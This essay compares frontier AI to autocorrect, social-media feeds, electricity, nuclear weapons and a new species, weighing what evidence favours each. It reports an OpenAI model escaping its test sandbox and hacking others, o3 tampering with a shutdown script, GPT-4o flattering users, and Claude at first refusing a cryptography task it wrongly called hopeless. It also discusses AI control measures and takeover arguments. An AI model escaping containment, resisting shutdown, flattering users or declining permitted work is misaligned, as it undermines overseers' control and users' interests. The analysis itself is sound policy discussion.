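Most people who mention autocorrect to a committee are drawing on experience rather than thinking about form and meaning. In their experience, its suggestions are sometimes wrong, but the errors have never mattered much. That experience is also a fair guide to much everyday use of frontier models. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy an email reads the result before sending it, and the worst outcome is usually embarrassment.

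However, people's experience with autocorrect depends on its errors being small, a person seeing each suggestion, and the keyboard doing nothing until somebody types.

The weakness found in HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, shows the problem with looking only for a model's errors. Its designers built it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for a US standard that had survived two years of expert review. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics. Cryptographers had estimated that breaking HAWK's smallest version would take 2^64 steps. The new attack needs about 2^38, or 67 million times fewer. The work took 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in usage fees. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and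 withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026).

The model did what the researcher wanted, and the result was bad for HAWK because it was correct. Experience with autocorrect leads people to expect harm when software fails, so they may not think to look for it when software succeeds. If banks had already been using the scheme and the researcher had been a thief, the model would have caused damage by working well.

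There was no damage. Nobody had deployed HAWK, its larger versions are still impractical to break, and Anthropic told the designers in June, weeks before it published. People find such flaws too. An attack that ran in an hour on a laptop broke SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition. Anthropic published a second result the same day as the HAWK one, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and the cryptographer Matthew Green judged the two "very different in quality" in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). As a layman, I find it more worrying that the researcher who ran the HAWK project had a background in theoretical computer science but was no expert in the branch of mathematics that HAWK relies on.

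### Who checks?

A person can check a keyboard's suggestion at a glance, but the AES result was much harder to check than to produce. Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers, who weren't cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check, because a person can run it and see whether it recovers the secret key.

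The Riemann proof was too long for people to read, so programs checked it. A person reading one line of the code per second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. The day after the release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) published a joint statement certifying the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the right theorem, and several independently written checking programs had gone through every step.

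Machine checking seems to be a good substitute for a human reader where it is available. Aaronson points out that, when he wrote, mathematicians had not needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean certificate, though they had retracted several that came without one. But machine checking is available only for proofs and, to some extent, code. No program can certify a diagnosis or a decision to stop someone's benefits. A person still has to check these, perhaps one who is reading her two-hundredth output of the week, and the model can produce them much faster than she can read them.

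### Does it act alone?

Gary Marcus, who testified at the 2023 hearing, thinks people misread the Riemann result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and he concludes that current AI could not have done it alone. He is probably right about this proof. The AES work also gives him some support, because Claude at first would not engage with the problem and kept reporting that there was nothing to find, and the researcher had to insist.

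After that, though, the researcher sent only three substantive prompts in three days, one of them just encouragement, while the model produced several hundred million tokens. On HAWK, the human contribution was mostly project management. One agent dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but a second found a way to make it work and persuaded the first. Torres also reports *Quanta Magazine*'s comparison of Alpöge's months of guidance with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The amount a model does alone evidently varies a lot between projects.

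I doubt that a frontier model's need for human guidance should reassure policymakers much, because the people best placed to misuse it are experts, who can supply that guidance.

Models have also sometimes acted against their operators' wishes. The OpenAI model in Engagious' script escaped its sandbox and hacked others, and autocorrect offers no precedent for that. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even skeptical computer scientists would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the most famous problems in mathematics. Both had happened by September, before the Riemann proof.

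Williams allows that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That would be a reason to expect slower change in most jobs, but not in cryptography, which is as abstract as those fields.

### How a feed chooses

Recommender systems raise different worries. Bender would object to classing them with chatbots, because Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that grouping recommender systems, chess programs and text generators together is part of the sales pitch. Cruz's reminder that AI "is not new" depends on the same grouping. Still, recommendation feeds have a long record of public use, and some of the reasons they went wrong apply to any system a company tunes on its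 users' reactions.

In rough outline, a feed's ranking system gathers some hundreds of posts that a user might see and estimates the chance that she will like, comment on, share or finish watching each one. It multiplies each chance by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Her reactions then become training data for the next round.

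The weights strongly affect the ranking. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Facebook had for a time counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry face. It scores 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. Another has a 4% chance of each and scores 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.24. The second post ranks higher, although it is less likely to get a like and four times as likely to get an angry face. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting to make users angry. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

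Recommender systems are a better guide to frontier models than autocorrect in one respect. They make a vast number of choices without a person approving each one, and they do so to optimize a measure that only approximates what their makers wanted.

### Why the harm took so long to measure

A single ranking looks harmless. If a feed does damage, it makes many people slightly worse off in ways that school, family and the news can also cause. Researchers also lost their comparison group once nearly everyone had joined, and the companies held the data.

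Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got around this by using the order in which Facebook opened to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. They compared students' mental health before and after Facebook arrived with that of students at colleges that didn't have it yet. Mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly equivalent to three people in a hundred changing their answer to an evenly split question. They published the study in 2022, about sixteen years after the last of those colleges joined. It provides little evidence about recommendations, because Facebook had hardly any until it introduced its News Feed in September 2006.

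The evidence that ranking itself does harm is weaker than the senators' regrets suggest. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of ranked ones for three months around the 2020 election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so ranking holds attention, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. A lawmaker who treats social media as proof that delaying regulation is harmful may be right, but the size of the harm is still disputed after twenty years. She will probably have to make decisions about chatbots before researchers have finished studying their effects.

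### From feeds to chatbots

The Institute for Law & AI lists "recommender", "coach" and "therapist" as names for AI in the role of an advisor. Chatbots now fill all three roles, and companies train them partly on what users approve of.

Flattery is the clearest result. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had begun to praise and agree with users to an absurd degree. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This closely resembles the angry-face problem. People click on things that flatter them as well as things that annoy them, and training on those clicks produces more of both.

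Dependence is harder to establish. In a trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it longest each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less. But the trial randomized only the kind of conversation and whether people used text or voice, not how much they used it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Among the 800 million weekly users it had then, that is 1.2 million people a week, so the small percentage is a poor reason to ignore the problem. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them worse, since many would have had such thoughts without it.

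Courts may reach a view before researchers do. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. They may differ from complaints about feeds in an important way, because a chatbot leaves a transcript of what it told one person, whereas a feed leaves a list of posts that other people wrote. The transcript makes it easier to see what happened, but no easier to prove what caused a death.

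### Where the likeness to feeds ends

A feed can only choose among existing posts, so its worst output is the worst post in the catalog, moved to the top. A frontier model can produce something new, such as the attack on HAWK, and as an agent it can also use what it produces. The harm a frontier model can do also depends heavily on its user's skill and intentions, whereas being good at using a feed doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

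The harms of recommender systems and frontier models also have to be measured differently. Researchers test whether a feed is harmful by averaging its effects over many people, because the effect on each person is slight. An average would miss the danger of a model that is useful to 99,999 users and helps one other user attack a hospital. Regulators who took social media as their reference class would probably commission useful surveys of teenagers but not think to test whether a model can break into a computer network.

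The time users spend on a system is also a poor warning sign for agents. A social media company earns more when people stay longer, but a business that gives a task to an agent wants it done quickly. A rule against designs that maximize engagement would not affect most of this work.

The table gives my reading of which harms a listener would notice if she had only one of the comparisons to go by.

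| Possible harm from frontier models | With autocorrect in mind | With recommender systems in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent but false statements | Visible, but seems minor | Partly visible, as misinformation that others wrote |
| Bias from training data | Visible to those who know the parrot argument | Visible |
| Flattery and dependence | Invisible | Visible |
| Harm to children | Invisible | Visible |
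| More output than people can check | Invisible | Visible |
| Pursuit of a measure its makers chose badly | Invisible | Visible |
| Misuse by skilled people | Invisible | Mostly invisible, apart from propaganda |
| Agents that act against their operators' wishes | Invisible | Invisible |
| A single event that harms very many people | Invisible | Invisible |

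## Is AI more like electricity, a nuclear weapon or a new species?

Arguments about the gravest harms from AI usually compare it to something bigger than autocorrect or recommender systems. In October the journalist Ezra Klein asked the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whether AI is an "alien mind", a new species or something more normal.

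Each comparison implies a different worst case. For electricity, it is house fires, electrocutions and a few decades of upheaval at work, all of which societies learned to manage. For nuclear weapons, it is a single decision that kills millions of people in an afternoon. For a new species, it is people permanently losing control of their future, which could happen without anyone deciding it should.

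### The case for electricity

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal", so they don't mean that AI is minor. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told machine-learning researchers that he puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, not of a hammer or a toothbrush. Their view is partly a description of AI today, partly a prediction, and partly an argument that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control.

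Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people lump together as "AI progress". Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often along with new jobs, habits and laws. Inventors can move fast, but most benefits and harms come from use, and how fast use spreads depends on people and organizations.

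Factories are their main example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for almost forty years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners who bought electric motors often just replaced the engine and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new ways of hiring and training, and workers with more discretion. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

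Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag in AI. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors already suspected.

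In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that a reader could accept their economic argument and reject their argument about safety, or the reverse. The safety worry is that AI systems become more capable, gain power as a result, and people then lose control of them. Researchers who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, mostly doubt that anyone can keep such a system from gaining power, so they work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power, which they call *control*.

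A company that lets an AI agent pay its bills can restrict the agent to one bank account, stop all payments automatically if the daily total passes a limit, make each payment reversible for a few days, and have a simpler program flag odd requests for a person to check. Engineers already use such methods on ordinary software, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. They also think companies have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control. A company would not give more important work to a robot that steals paperclips when asked to get some "as quickly as possible". Waymo, a cautious maker of self-driving cars, has outlasted Cruise, which moved faster, had worse accidents and lost its license.

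### What electricity leaves out

The most common objection to comparing AI to electricity is that electricity has no goals, whereas an AI agent looks for ways around obstacles because its makers trained it to finish tasks. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the essay and lists ways in which AI fits the history of technology, including bubbles, monopolies and a chaotic early period for safety. But he raises a related objection, that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas AI may come to build better AI.

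Critics also object that slow effects can still be dangerous. Coal took more than a century to spread through the world economy, while its carbon dioxide built up. Governments had time to act, but most didn't use it. The comparison with electricity also relies on how quickly typical or careful users adopt a technology, and the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users matter more. The same nonprofit wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* notes that hospitals were slow to buy sepsis software, but that 76% of doctors in one study already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. In the nonprofit's scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face few of the barriers that slowed factory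 owners.

Ordinary computer security assumes that a company knows which software it can trust, since nobody expects a spam filter to work against its owner deliberately. An intelligence agency can't assume this about its own staff, so it vets them for loyalty as well as restricting their access to secrets. The AI Futures Project accepts that control is valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but expects control to fail against much more capable systems. It wants something closer to vetting for those systems.

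Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show this. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project doubts this distinction. It points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too: on Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. It also cites the economist Tyler Cowen's description, in early March 2020, of "base-raters" who took the outside view and wrongly thought the worst COVID-19 scenarios unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly.

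Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because, they say, AI risk has no useful reference class. Yet they base their forecast of slow diffusion on the reference class of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. The two claims are compatible because a class can have a good record on one outcome and none on another. The history of electricity provides evidence about how long factories take to reorganize, but none about what a system with goals does when somebody tries to stop it. Anyone who cites electricity to show that an AI catastrophe is improbable is claiming more than the comparison's defenders do.

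Other critics dislike the word "normal". Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant "predictable", since cars and social media surprised people too, and they admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a more accurate title. Watters's *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026) treats the word as a rhetorical choice. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't cover laws against harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. A minister who takes "normal" to mean that AI should be left unregulated has misunderstood, because societies regulate electricity heavily, including the shape of plugs.

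### The case for nuclear weapons

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons worry about what it could help somebody do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could lower the barriers to making biological and chemical weapons. In 2022, researchers used a drug-design system to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents, some potentially deadlier than any known one. Somebody would still have to make and deliver them, but if AI overcomes those obstacles too, the worst case belongs with nuclear weapons rather than faulty wiring. Nuclear technology also scores high on dread in Slovic's ratings, so a listener may accept the comparison out of fear, whether or not it is accurate.

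The second likeness between AI and the atom bomb is rivalry between states. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years after Hiroshima. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that Donald Trump told world leaders at the United Nations in September that whoever wins at "super intelligence" wins outright. A government that believes this has a reason to accept risks it would otherwise refuse, because caution might hand victory to a rival. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, published by the think tank RAND, that people can make AI safe to live with only if competing powers first have a stable enough security arrangement.

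The third similarity is more hopeful, because governments have had some success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep this promise. Its inspectors track nuclear material by weight and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

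In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect, audit and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. O'Donnell, in MIT Technology Review, mentions a proposal by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, to control AI models as governments control uranium. Schmidt and two co-authors have also suggested a form of deterrence, in which each great power would sabotage any rival project that came close to dominance, so that none would try to achieve it.

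Nuclear agencies have a less encouraging record on timing. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first bomb. Inspectors missed a secret program in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American alliances probably did as much as inspections to keep the number of nuclear states low, because countries such as West Germany and Japan didn't need bombs of their own.

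### Software isn't uranium

Plutonium is hard to make, and a thief who takes a kilogram leaves the owner with a kilogram less. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send abroad in a little over two hours. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers a model called LLaMA, and somebody posted it publicly about a week later.

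Narayanan and Kapoor add that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, training a model costs little for a state, and the cost of matching a given model's performance falls every year. They also think that trying to confine AI to a few firms would do harm. If most applications depended on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, as happened with computer worms that targeted Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

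Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that governments should guard the computer chips rather than a model's file. Training the most capable models takes data centers full of specialized chips, which are expensive and use a lot of power, so an inspector could find them. Running a model takes chips too, so a thief with the file and a handful of chips could run only a few copies, while the model's maker runs enough for a billion users. Even so, one copy might be enough for somebody who wants help with a single weapon.

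AI also differs from warheads in having household uses. OpenAI's products had 1.2 billion weekly users by September, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and a licensing system strict enough to stop a terrorist would burden many of them. The IAEA solved a version of this problem, because uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs, but there are only hundreds of power stations.

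Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nuclear power is the better comparison, at least for accidents. States raced to build bombs but not unsafe power stations, because the people living near a power station bear most of the risk. Chernobyl complicates this argument because its fallout reached other countries. Workers at a Swedish power station detected it two days after the accident, and some British farmers faced restrictions on selling sheep until 2012. A failure in software connected to the internet may spread even more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't address the rivalry argument where it is strongest.

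### The case for a new species

Humans are neither the strongest nor the fastest animals, yet every other large species now depends on what people choose to do. A 2018 estimate by the biologist Yinon Bar-On and colleagues put people at 36% of the total mass of mammals on Earth, their livestock at 60% and wild mammals at 4%. People endangered gorillas unintentionally, because they wanted timber, farmland and minerals, and the gorillas could do nothing about it. If humans owe their position to intelligence, building something more intelligent puts that position at risk, even if it has no wish to harm people. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

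Swoboda and colleagues set out the usual argument in steps. People find it hard to specify what they want, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to its goal would help a system achieve almost any goal. A system that can improve AI might then improve itself repeatedly and overtake its makers. When they notice that its goal is slightly wrong and try to correct or stop the system, it has a reason to resist and the ability to succeed.

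Each step is uncertain. If the steps were independent, their probabilities would multiply, so four steps with an 80% chance each would give a 41% chance overall, and four with a 50% chance each would give 6%. But the steps aren't independent. A system that had overtaken its makers would be more likely to resist them successfully, so multiplying separate guesses can understate the overall chance.

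Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking intelligence on a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and AI above them. They say that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Human biology has changed little since people lived by hunting, but human power has grown enormously through tools and knowledge. Modern humans lived for almost 300,000 years before anyone farmed, so a large brain evidently wasn't enough by itself to produce that power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will add to the power of the people who use it, and that no AI will be more intelligent in a useful sense than people working with AI.

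The AI Futures Project answers that a quantity can be unclear in close comparisons and clear in extreme ones. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but both were cleverer than a tree shrew. The history of tools can also support the other side, because a language model doesn't start where the first humans did. It learns from much of what people have written, including manuals. Chess is a reason to be cautious about relying on teams of people and AI, because a person with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years but eventually had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this but attribute it to speed, which they think matters in few other jobs.

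### Designed or evolved?

The main objection to the species comparison is that AI did not evolve by natural selection, which favored animals that competed for food, feared death and spread their genes. Companies build models to be useful and drop the ones that aren't. On this view, dogs are a better comparison from biology. People bred them from wolves over thousands of years by keeping the animals they liked, and dogs are loyal to people in a way that wolves are not. AI also can't sustain itself, since people own the data centers and pay for the electricity.

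"Designed" is a misleading word for a language model, because engineers design the training process but nobody chooses the billions of numbers that come out of it. Training is more like breeding than like building a bridge. Selection can also produce creatures that care about something other than what it selected for. Natural selection favored humans who had many surviving children, yet some of their descendants use contraception because they enjoy sex and don't want children. Similarly, a model rewarded for pleasing answers might learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany them in training. Dog breeders had thousands of years, could see what each animal did, and were always smarter than the dogs, advantages that AI developers may not have.

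Experiments on shutdown illustrate the dispute. In 2025 the research group Palisade told OpenAI's o3 model that it might be shut down partway through a series of math problems and that it should allow this. In 7 of 100 runs, the model tampered with the shutdown script to keep working. Some readers took this as a survival instinct. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then clarified in the instructions that the shutdown took priority over the math problems, and the tampering disappeared. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, as its training had encouraged. That counts against the idea that it feared death as an animal does, but it fits the argument about goals, because a model that keeps running can solve more math problems.

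Base rates don't settle which comparison fits AI best, since Freitas-Groff's figure for new species depends almost entirely on whether the class is humans or all the great apes. Sinha instead objects that talk of rogue minds misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no such effect on people's worries about present harms, though the effect on lawmaking could be different.

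### Evidence that would favor each comparison

The three camps disagree on at least four questions whose answers would change somebody's mind: how fast AI spreads, how much it acts on its own, whether people can undo its effects, and how easily others can copy it. The table gives examples of evidence that would favor each comparison.

| Crux | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | New species |
|---|---|---|---|
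| Speed of spread | Firms take decades to reorganize, even when the models improve quickly | One state gains a decisive lead and its rivals rush to match it | AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody outside the companies can keep up |
| Autonomy | Agents do little of consequence without supervision | Great harm happens when a person intends it | Agents pursue aims that their operators tried to prevent |
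| Reversibility | People can fix mistakes one system at a time | A single use does damage that nobody can repair | People try to stop a system and fail |
| Ease of copying | Wide availability does more good than harm | Scarce chips keep the most dangerous abilities in few hands | Systems copy themselves without permission |

### Speed of spread

Less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, about one person in seven worldwide. Electricity had spread far less by 1886, four years after Edison's power station opened. But a person who asks for one recipe a week counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a forty-hour week. The AI Futures Project thinks hours are the wrong measure, because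 a government official could adopt a disastrous policy on a chatbot's advice after a single session.

The economy looked fairly ordinary in May, when Thompson noted average growth and American unemployment below 5%. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), addressed to historians in November, describes people's uptake of generative AI as entirely normal, even boring.

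*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides some of the best evidence that ability on tests doesn't translate directly into work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for first attempts and miss the key findings. These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of benchmarks. However, two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center, and 82% against an employee's standard is a substantial score. A lab with many such models might still move much faster than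 before.

The speed of research inside AI companies matters more to the species comparison than the number of users does. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its index of capabilities had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of its production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true, because AI's help may be what keeps the rate steady if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The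 measured index deserves more weight than the interview, since the chief of an AI company has reasons to describe its products as powerful.

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

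All the authors of the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Their forecasts have swung before. In April 2025, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that matches top people at nearly everything, and by that November they had moved these to 2030, 2033 and 2035. A forecast that moves by years within months may be following the evidence closely, but officials shouldn't plan around a single version of it.

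Narayanan and his colleagues have since paid more attention to self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take it seriously and want to measure it. In their first test, AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. The researchers think AI has improved quickly at tasks a program can mark and much less at open-ended ones. This matches Epoch's results.

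Both camps have stated when the electricity comparison would stop applying. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything people do at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. The signatories agree that AI is a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be one. The normal-technology camp has therefore already agreed to give up the comparison if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Narayanan also said in his July talk that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself.

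### Autonomy

Senator Hawley once asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. In September 2026 he chaired a hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI", a phrase closer to the comparison with a new species than to either of those. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified there about incidents such as an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

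That incident partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that badly behaved systems would fail early tests, and this one did misbehave in a test environment rather than while running a hospital. But a test environment is a form of control, and the control failed. The incident is hard to fit into the electricity comparison because electrical faults don't look for ways out of a laboratory. It also doesn't show that the model had lasting aims of its own, as the species comparison assumes, since a system may break a rule just to finish a task.

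METR's other review is relevant to how reassuring the lack of a disaster should be. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

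Their reason for agreeing matters as much as their agreement. If safeguards kept the risk low, better models with the same safeguards might be safe too, just as more powerful appliances can run safely on good wiring. If the models weren't capable enough to do much harm, the risk could rise with each new one. Epoch's finding that models settle for first attempts is also reassuring only for now, since later models may keep trying. It would support the electricity comparison if a very capable model had tried many times to get past its controls and failed.

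The comparison to nuclear weapons doesn't depend on AI being autonomous, because a person can choose its goals, as the researcher who directed the attack on HAWK did.

### Reversibility

Most AI failures so far have been easy to undo. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme before anyone had used it. Stock prices plunged for a few minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, and regulators then introduced new automatic trading halts. These cases fit the comparison with electricity, where someone can replace a blown fuse.

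The electricity comparison is less reassuring for the whole system than for a single appliance, which anyone can unplug. No country could switch off its grid for a month without many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor want people to be able to intervene when an AI system goes wrong. Intervening will get harder as firms dismiss the staff who could do the work without AI, even if the AI never resists. Records of how long hospitals or banks can keep working during an AI outage would be useful evidence of this dependence, and easy to collect.

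Nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, but states can give up their bombs, as South Africa did around 1990 when it dismantled all six of its own. With AI, possession may be the harder part to reverse. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it. If the model later proves useful for making a pathogen, the company must rely on other defenses, such as checks by firms that sell DNA. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort there anyway, since those defenses would also help against terrorists who don't use AI.

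An established species is even harder to remove. Australian officials released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles in the sugar fields, and the toads are still spreading. The equivalent for AI would be a model that kept running on computers its makers didn't control after they had tried to shut it down. One confirmed case lasting several months would be stronger evidence for the species comparison than any experiment with a simulated shutdown.

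The two camps disagree less on this question than their comparisons suggest. In the joint statement, both said that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions. So someone who calls AI a normal technology and someone who calls it a new species can support the same limits for now. They would start to disagree when a company says that its next model deserves more trust.

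### Ease of copying

How well the nuclear comparison fits AI depends partly on how easily models can be copied. If anyone can copy a dangerous model, the world faces something worse than the spread of nuclear weapons, and the IAEA's methods won't work on it. If only a few companies have enough chips for the most dangerous abilities, those methods might work, but the danger is smaller. An agency like the IAEA is most useful in between, when a model is dangerous but hard to build.

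The evidence on where AI falls in that range is mixed. LLaMA leaked in a week, and companies have since published far more capable models on purpose. But the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run only on computers those companies control or rent. The useful measure is the delay between the first model with a dangerous ability and the first downloadable model that matches it. If the delay is several years, as it was between the American and Soviet bombs, governments have time to prepare or to agree on limits. If it is a few months, a treaty would come too late, and money spent on vaccines, secure software and screening of DNA orders would do more good.

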